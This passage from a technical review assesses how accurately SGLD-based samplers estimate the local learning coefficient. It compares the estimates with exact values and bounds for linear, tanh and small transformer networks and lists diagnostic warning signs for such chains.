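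The models always have two parameters, so the number of parameters cannot explain the growing error. A likely cause is that the chains were too short. The exact values match a loss that rises as the power 2D of θ1 + θ2, and as the power 4D along the line θ1 + θ2 = 0, where D = (r^L − 1)/(r − 1). At depth 5 and r = 2, these powers are 62 and 124. Such a loss is practically zero until the weights come close to 1, but in 10,000 steps the noise spreads each weight by only about 0.3, so the sampler rarely reaches the part of the loss that determines the estimate. The spare weights of deep linear networks cause a similar problem.

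Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings for every network and note that SGLD is sensitive to them. Their test therefore shows how SGLD performs without tuning, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland chose step sizes using the exact values. Longer chains might remove much of the error, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report no test of this. For r = 2 and depth 5, the exact calculation took 220 seconds and SGLD took 581, although on different hardware.

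### A hidden loss floor and noisy loss values

In the linear tests, the starting loss that the estimator subtracts was exactly zero. In a real network, training may stop before it reaches a minimum, and the lowest loss nearby is unknown. The loss on a batch is also a noisy measurement of the full loss.

Cai studied both problems on the losses u² and u²v², again with exact gradients and nβ = 10,000. Cai added a constant of 100 to the loss and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each measurement, and averaged 64 measurements at every step. The table gives the mean of five runs for each of four estimators.

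| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rise in loss, with the true floor and no noise | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Mean rise above the lowest measured loss | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance of the measured loss | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| Variance after subtracting the noise | 0.576 | 0.431 |

The second estimator fails because the lowest of about 70,000 noisy measurements is roughly 0.001 below the true minimum. Multiplying this difference by 10,000 gives an error of about 10.

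Imai's variance estimator needs no floor, but it multiplies the variance by (nβ)², which also magnifies the measurement noise. Averaging 64 measurements leaves a noise variance of 0.002²/64, which adds 6.25 to the estimate. Cai's shift-invariant variance estimator (SIVE) estimates the noise's contribution from the spread of the 64 measurements at each step and subtracts it. Cai proved that this correction is unbiased for the path the chain has taken, if the measurements are independent of the chain's movements.

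Against λ = 1/2, SIVE has a relative error of −0.15 for u² and +0.14 for u²v². Most of this error comes from the chain, not the noise correction. With this step size, a perfect variance measurement would give 0.554 for u². At this temperature, a perfect sampler would give 0.425 for u²v². SIVE is within one standard deviation of both. It corrects for noise but leaves the errors from the step size, the temperature and the pull.

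Cai then compared the estimators on five small ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits and whose exact coefficients are unknown. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the usual mean-based estimate, which subtracts the loss at the starting point, averaged 373, while SIVE, a variance estimate, averaged 228. On a quadratic loss, a pull multiplies each direction's contribution by a factor f < 1 in the mean-based estimate and by f² in the variance estimate. A variance estimate well below the mean-based one therefore suggests that the pull is suppressing curved directions.

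Results from changing the strength of the pull support this explanation. Cai varied the permitted radius around the trained parameters by a factor of eight, and the SIVE estimate after 100 epochs rose from 70 to 894. The coefficient of a fixed point does not depend on this radius, so Cai treats the number as a measurement at a chosen scale rather than an estimate of λ.

The noise correction also changed the apparent trend during training. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while SIVE rose. At epoch 40, measurement noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected value. The test on u² and u²v² supports the correction, but no exact values are available to check whether the complexity of these networks really rose.

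### Exact values and bounds for future tests

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest applying the two-variable algorithm to larger models by freezing all but two of a network's weights and calculating the exact coefficient for the remaining two. Researchers already estimate coefficients for selected groups of weights by sampling, so they could check an estimate for those two weights against the exact value. The calculation works only if the loss is equivalent to a polynomial, and the authors know of no algorithm for three or more variables that avoids a full resolution of singularities.

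*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a bound for networks with one hidden layer, including those with smooth activation functions such as tanh and swish. Twice the coefficient is at most the rank of the Fisher information matrix plus a count of powers that appear in the activation function's Taylor series. The count starts with the smallest power and continues as long as the sum of the powers does not exceed the number of input weights of the spare hidden units. The count also cannot exceed the number of those units' output weights.

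A tanh network with one input, three hidden units, one output and a true function of zero has a Fisher matrix of rank zero at the point where all six weights are zero. An upper bound on the local learning coefficient λ at that point comes from counting terms in the series of tanh, starting with the lowest power. Each term uses up an amount equal to its power, from a total of 3. The series contains only odd powers, and with one input and one output there is one term for each. The first term uses 1, and the remaining 2 covers two thirds of the cubic term, which needs 3. This gives 2λ ≤ 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, so λ ≤ 5/6, compared with 3 for a regular model with six parameters.

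With one input, Kurumadani's bound equals the exact coefficient wherever earlier work had found the exact value, so this small network could be used to test estimates. With two or more inputs, the bound can be too high. For a network with two 2×2 matrices, no activation function and a true function of zero, the bound is 2 and the exact value is 3/2. Kurumadani compares the bound with known exact values, not with sampled estimates.

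*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives formulas for the local learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, trained to add numbers modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, the coefficient at a typical solution is K(3p − 1)/2, as long as the network is not too wide. This is K/2 less than half the parameter count, because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the network's output. For p = 53 and K = 128, the formula gives 10,112, and half the parameter count is 10,176. A sampler would need an error well below 1 per cent to tell these apart, so typical solutions are a poor test of whether it detects degeneracy.

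The paper also derives a formula for the solution the network reaches late in training, and uses sampled estimates to test how the coefficient depends on p and K. Like the order preservation rate, this test cannot detect an error of the same percentage in every estimate. The authors believe their closed formulas are the first for networks with nonlinear activations, but Kurumadani cites earlier results by Aoyagi, including one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

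Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that exact results also exist for factor analysis, a statistical model that explains many observed variables through a few hidden ones. The 2026 results on low-rank adaptation by Ferry, Monod and Yano could be used to test a sampler inside a large nonlinear network. If a sampled estimate disagreed with their value, the error could come from either the sampler or their linear approximation of the network. Repeating the sampling on the linear approximation would show which.

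## What a good score says about a large network

Nobody knows the exact learning coefficient of a language model or an image classifier. Researchers who estimate it infer that the method should work for other networks because it gave roughly correct values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Furman and Lau compare this to experimental physics, where physicists check a procedure against a known value and can then use it when the value is unknown.

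### What carries over

The linear tests show that a network's size alone does not make the method fail. The estimates followed the exact values from about 100 to 1 million, and in 2025 the better samplers did so over a range of step sizes. Before these tests, it was reasonable to doubt that a chain of 50,000 steps could give a useful estimate for a network with tens of millions of parameters.

Ordinary networks also have some of the same degeneracies. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that a ReLU unit active for every input behaves like a linear unit. The weights on either side of a layer of such units therefore have the same degeneracies as a deep linear network. Other degeneracies depend on the nonlinearity. For example, if a unit is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss.

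Most applications of the local learning coefficient need only the order of the estimates to be right, because they compare checkpoints from one training run or networks that differ in a single training setting. Tests on linear networks suggest that this order is more reliable than the values.

Furman and Lau conclude that a well-tuned estimator is reliable for deep linear networks. They write that its accuracy on nonlinear networks can't be established until mathematicians derive exact values for more models. Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier. They state that those estimates "cannot be calibrated", so they compare them only with each other.

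### Coefficients that no linear network has

The global learning coefficient equals half the codimension of the optimal set in deep linear networks, but not in general. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that extrapolations from linear networks must account for this.

The earlier tanh network has one input, three hidden units, one output and all six weights at zero. For its output to be zero everywhere, the weights must satisfy three conditions, one for each hidden unit, so half the codimension is 3/2. But by Kurumadani's bound, λ is at most 5/6.

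This difference affects what a sampler has to measure. In a linear network with two matrices, a special parameter has the same coefficient as typical points on the largest piece of the optimal set, where λ is half the number of curved directions. A chain that drifts onto this piece can therefore get the right value by measuring curvature alone. Curvature alone is not enough in the tanh network if the bound is exact, as it is in every known case with one input, because λ is then 5/6, which is not half of a whole number. It is also not enough in the two-parameter nonlinear networks, where SGLD's estimates were up to 75 per cent too low.

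### Noisy data and the choice of temperature

The linear networks in the benchmarks can represent the true function exactly, and Furman and Lau note that this guarantees relatively finite variance, a technical condition of Watanabe's theory. The condition requires all optimal parameters to make the same predictions, and it limits how much the excess loss can vary between examples. It is hard to check for a language model.

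Furman and Lau also used targets without noise, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland define their dataset with Gaussian noise. Noise-free targets hide a cost of sampling at the theoretical temperature. With noisy data, the batch gradient is random even at the optimum. For a model that fits its data well and uses the log loss, the variance of the gradient along a direction, from one example to the next, equals the curvature h. A batch of b examples then adds noise to each SGLD step, and the ratio of this extra noise to the intended noise is

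(η·nβ·h) · nβ/(4b)

The estimate for that direction rises by the same proportion. At the settings Furman and Lau used for the largest networks (η = 2×10⁻⁸, nβ = 72,400, b = 500), a direction with curvature 10 would contribute about 50 per cent too much, and one with curvature 100 would contribute about six times the right amount. Without noise in the targets, the errors in these two directions are below 5 per cent, apart from the smaller batch effect described earlier.

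This helps explain why applied work uses lower values of nβ. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used nβ = 30, about 2,400 times lower than in the large linear tests, with batches of 1,024. The same formula gives an excess of about 0.01 per cent for a curvature of 10. But the linear tests give little evidence about accuracy at nβ = 30, because they covered only nβ values of about 8,700 and 72,400.

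At nβ = 30, the sampler measures the loss surface on a coarser scale. The average rise in loss is the estimate divided by nβ, so an estimate of 60 would mean that the samples' loss is 2 higher than the trained model's. Always answering zero in this regression task gives an average loss of only about 8. The transformer and linear settings also count different directions. By the one-direction formula, the sampler has not settled in directions with curvature below about 0.2 in the transformer study, while the limit in the linear tests is about 0.015. A direction with curvature 0.05 contributes 97 per cent of its exact share at the linear settings and 22 per cent at the transformer settings.

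The higher temperature has an advantage in degenerate directions because it allows larger steps. For the loss u²v², the loss begins to affect a chain that starts at zero when nβ·(ηT)² approaches 1/2, where T is the number of steps. This quantity reaches about 0.5 by the end of burn-in in the transformer study, but it is only 0.07 near the end of the run at the settings for the largest linear networks. The loss matters sooner in wide networks, where many weights act together, but the comparison shows that a lower nβ does not make every error worse. Running the linear benchmark at nβ = 30 would show how the errors balance and would take no more compute than the existing tests.

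The two-layer language model that Lau and colleagues sampled, with about 3.4 million parameters, is further from the tested settings. They used β = 1/log(100), which suggests n = 100 and an nβ of about 22. They set the localisation strength γ to 100, although they advise at most 10 for difficult cases. With these settings, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its exact share. The estimates were very similar across ten training runs, which fits their stated aim of checking consistency, but strong localisation also makes estimates more alike.

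### Starting points that are not minima

In the benchmarks, the chain starts at an exact optimum or at the end of a long training run on noise-free data. Applied work often starts it at a checkpoint from the middle of training, where the loss can still fall. λ is defined only at a local minimum, so such a checkpoint has no exact value to compare the estimate with.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* argues that the estimator is defined at any parameter and gives stable values if researchers choose the settings carefully, especially γ. Stable values are useful for detecting changes, but they are not evidence that the values are learning coefficients.

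The problem grows with nβ. If the chain finds a region where the loss is lower by 0.001, the estimate falls by 72 at the benchmark temperature and by 0.03 at nβ = 30. This is another practical reason to use a low nβ. The linear tests don't cover this case either.

### When only relative changes matter

The percentage error in the linear tests varied between networks, so it could in principle change the order of the estimates. SGLD's estimates were too low at special parameters, while the adaptive samplers' were too high mainly at generic ones. But both patterns exaggerate the gap between more and less degenerate parameters of the same network, so the order is usually still right.

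But a sampler that measures only curvature can reverse the order. Take two 50×50 matrices:

| Parameter | Exact λ | Half the number of curved directions |
|---|---|---|
| True rank 12, both matrices of rank 12 | 1069.5 | 528 |
| True rank 12, both matrices of rank 25 | 1069.5 | 937.5 |
| True rank 14, both matrices of rank 14 | 1088 | 602 |

If training moved the network from the first parameter to the second, the estimate would rise by 78 per cent while λ stayed the same. If training then moved it to the third, the estimate would fall by one third while λ rose. The order preservation rate of Hitchcock and Hoogland does not test for such errors, because it compares special parameters of networks with very different widths.

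The ResNet18 experiments illustrate the difficulty. Lau and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and a higher momentum were each associated with a lower estimate and a higher test accuracy. For each set of experiments, they chose the sampler settings in one calibration run and kept them fixed so that the estimates would be comparable. They removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and report that these were rare and did not change the curves.

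Comparing networks with the same sampler settings is fair only if the sampler's error is similar for every network. In the learning-rate experiments, the chains ran for 3,000 steps with a step size of 2×10⁻⁷. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, and the chains do not settle within 3,000 steps in directions with curvature below about 0.4. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the loss is, although λ does not. The learning rate affects steepness because plain gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. That limit is 400 for the lowest rate tested, 0.005, and 10 for the highest, 0.2. If a high learning rate also flattens the other directions, the estimate could fall even without any change in λ. The results fit both a lower λ and this sampling error, and a longer chain would help to separate them.

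The transformer study has a similar weakness. Its two-layer transformer, with 2.65 million parameters, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The network memorised the training problems when there were few different ones and learned a general method when there were many. At intermediate numbers, it learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* explains the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. This explanation requires the coefficient of the memorising solution to rise with the number of problems and overtake that of the general one. The estimates follow this pattern, but the paper reports that the chains for the final networks trained on few problems had not fully settled. If their loss was still rising, those estimates are too low, which would make the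 coefficient's rise look steeper than it is.

### One attention head

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSProp-scaled SGLD on a transformer, to see whether the ranking from the linear networks would hold. The model has four layers with eight attention heads each and no other hidden layers, and they trained it for 75,000 steps on a large collection of text. They estimated the coefficient of single heads by sampling a head's weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Each head has only about 33,000 weights, so the experiment tests the samplers on a different kind of network but not on a large sampling problem.

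They ran both samplers at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³, at many checkpoints, and show the results for one head in the third layer. Since they had no exact value, they judged the samplers by consistency. RMSProp scaling gave similar curves over training at more of the step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, RMSProp scaling returned no number, whereas SGLD can return plausible but wrong estimates without any obvious warning.

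SGLD's estimates change with the step size, so at most one of the different values can be right. RMSProp scaling gives more stable estimates, but a stable estimate can still have a constant error, and on small linear networks the estimates with RMSProp scaling were consistently too high at generic parameters. The experiment is good evidence that RMSProp scaling is easier to tune on a real model, but weak evidence that it is accurate there.

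### Warning signs when the answer is unknown

The linear tests support several checks that need no exact value.

| Sign | Likely problem | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still rising at the end of the run | Estimate too low | Degenerate directions that do not yet affect the loss |
| Average acceptance probability below 0.9 | Step too large, estimate too high | Every kind of underestimate |
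| Spikes in the loss, or divergence | Step too large | Smaller errors in stable chains |
| Negative estimate | The chain found a lower loss than at its start | Smaller drops, which only reduce the estimate |
| The estimate changes with the step size | At most one value is right | An error that is the same at every step size |

The published advice on acceptance appears to be reversed. Furman and Lau recommend increasing the step size when average acceptance is below 0.9, which lowers acceptance further. They also suggest decreasing the step size when acceptance is above 0.95 to save computation, although a smaller step needs a longer chain. Lau and colleagues repeat the advice. The sensible reading is to decrease the step size when acceptance is below 0.9 and to consider increasing it when acceptance is above 0.95.

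The printed formula for the acceptance probability defines the step size as half the one in the SGLD update, and it omits the minus sign in front of the loss. Entering the SGLD step size unchanged would give an acceptance probability that is too low.

The same acceptance also corresponds to different errors at different network sizes. For a quadratic loss with equally curved directions and exact gradients, an acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to an overestimate of about 3 per cent with a thousand directions and 0.3 per cent with a million, so 0.9 is a strict limit for large networks. The average acceptance for a settled chain on a quadratic loss cannot fall below 0.5, however large the step, because the size of the gradient is equally likely to increase or decrease. Furman and Lau report 0.53 for their sample network with 60 million parameters, which is so close to this floor that it gives little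 idea of how large the error is. Lau and colleagues do not plot the error against the acceptance, although they had both numbers for the linear networks.

Practitioners also disagree about how flat a loss trace must be. Lau and colleagues want it to be truly flat. The researchers in the transformer study used the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test that compares the start and end of a chain, and it suggested that most of their chains were far from settled. They considered the test oversensitive and instead used the percentage difference between the start and end, which was below 1 per cent for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 per cent for 22. A small drift is reassuring if all directions are close to settling, but less so if some have barely begun to contribute.

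A chain can pass all these checks and still give a poor estimate. In the ten-matrix network with width 1000 and true rank 300, a chain that measures only curvature looks settled but gives an estimate 35 per cent too low. With nβ = 72,400 and exact gradients, an acceptance between 0.9 and 0.95 requires a step size of roughly 3×10⁻¹⁰ to 5×10⁻¹⁰, and a 50,000-step chain at those step sizes is in this state. The estimate is nearly the same for every step size between 2×10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁹, so comparing step sizes would not reveal the error. The spare weights would need more than a million steps to affect the loss.
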